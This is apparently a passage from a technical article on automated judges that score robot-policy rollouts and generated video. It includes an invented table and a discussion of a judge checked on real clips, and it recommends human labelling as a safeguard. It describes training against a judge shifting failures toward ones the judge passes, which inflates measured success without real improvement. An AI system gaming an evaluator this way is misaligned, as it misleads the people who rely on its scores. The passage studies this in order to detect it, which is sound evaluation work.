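A judge's recall and specificity are measured on a particular set of recordings. Specificity averages over different kinds of failure, so it changes when their mix changes. Suppose a judge passes every success, 5% of obvious failures and 70% of failures that look like successes. The table shows how this judge would score two versions of a policy over 100 rollouts each.

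| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 40 | 40 |
| Obvious failures | 54 | 24 |
| Failures that look like successes | 6 | 36 |
| Specificity | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Measured success rate | 47% | 66% |

The success rate measured by the judge rises by 19 points although the policy succeeds no more often than before. Training against a judge can produce this shift because it rewards whatever the judge passes. The numbers are plausible given the basket loop, where the share of failures that the classifier passed rose unevenly from an average of 5% in the first round to a peak of 32% in the sixth.

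Checking a judge on real footage doesn't test how it handles errors found only in generated video, such as an object changing shape when the gripper touches it or an arm passing through a table. Wu and Gao checked their judge on real clips, then used it to score 455 generated videos. The success rates it gave the seven policies differed from their real rates by an average of 1.73 points. The judge's known error rates would predict a larger gap, unless the real rates were, on average, only about four points from 23%, the rate at which its false positives and false negatives cancel out. Otherwise, mistakes in the generated videos must have offset the judge's mistakes. The close match doesn't show that the judge assessed the generated videos correctly.

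The most direct safeguard is to have people label some recordings from each new policy or type of footage. About 40 labelled failures from each of two policies would usually be enough to detect a drop in specificity from 0.95 to 0.70, the difference that reversed the ranking in the invented example. Detecting a drop from 0.90 to 0.85 would take nearly 700 labelled failures from each policy, but a drop that small would raise the measured success rate by only 2.5 points if the true rate were 50%.
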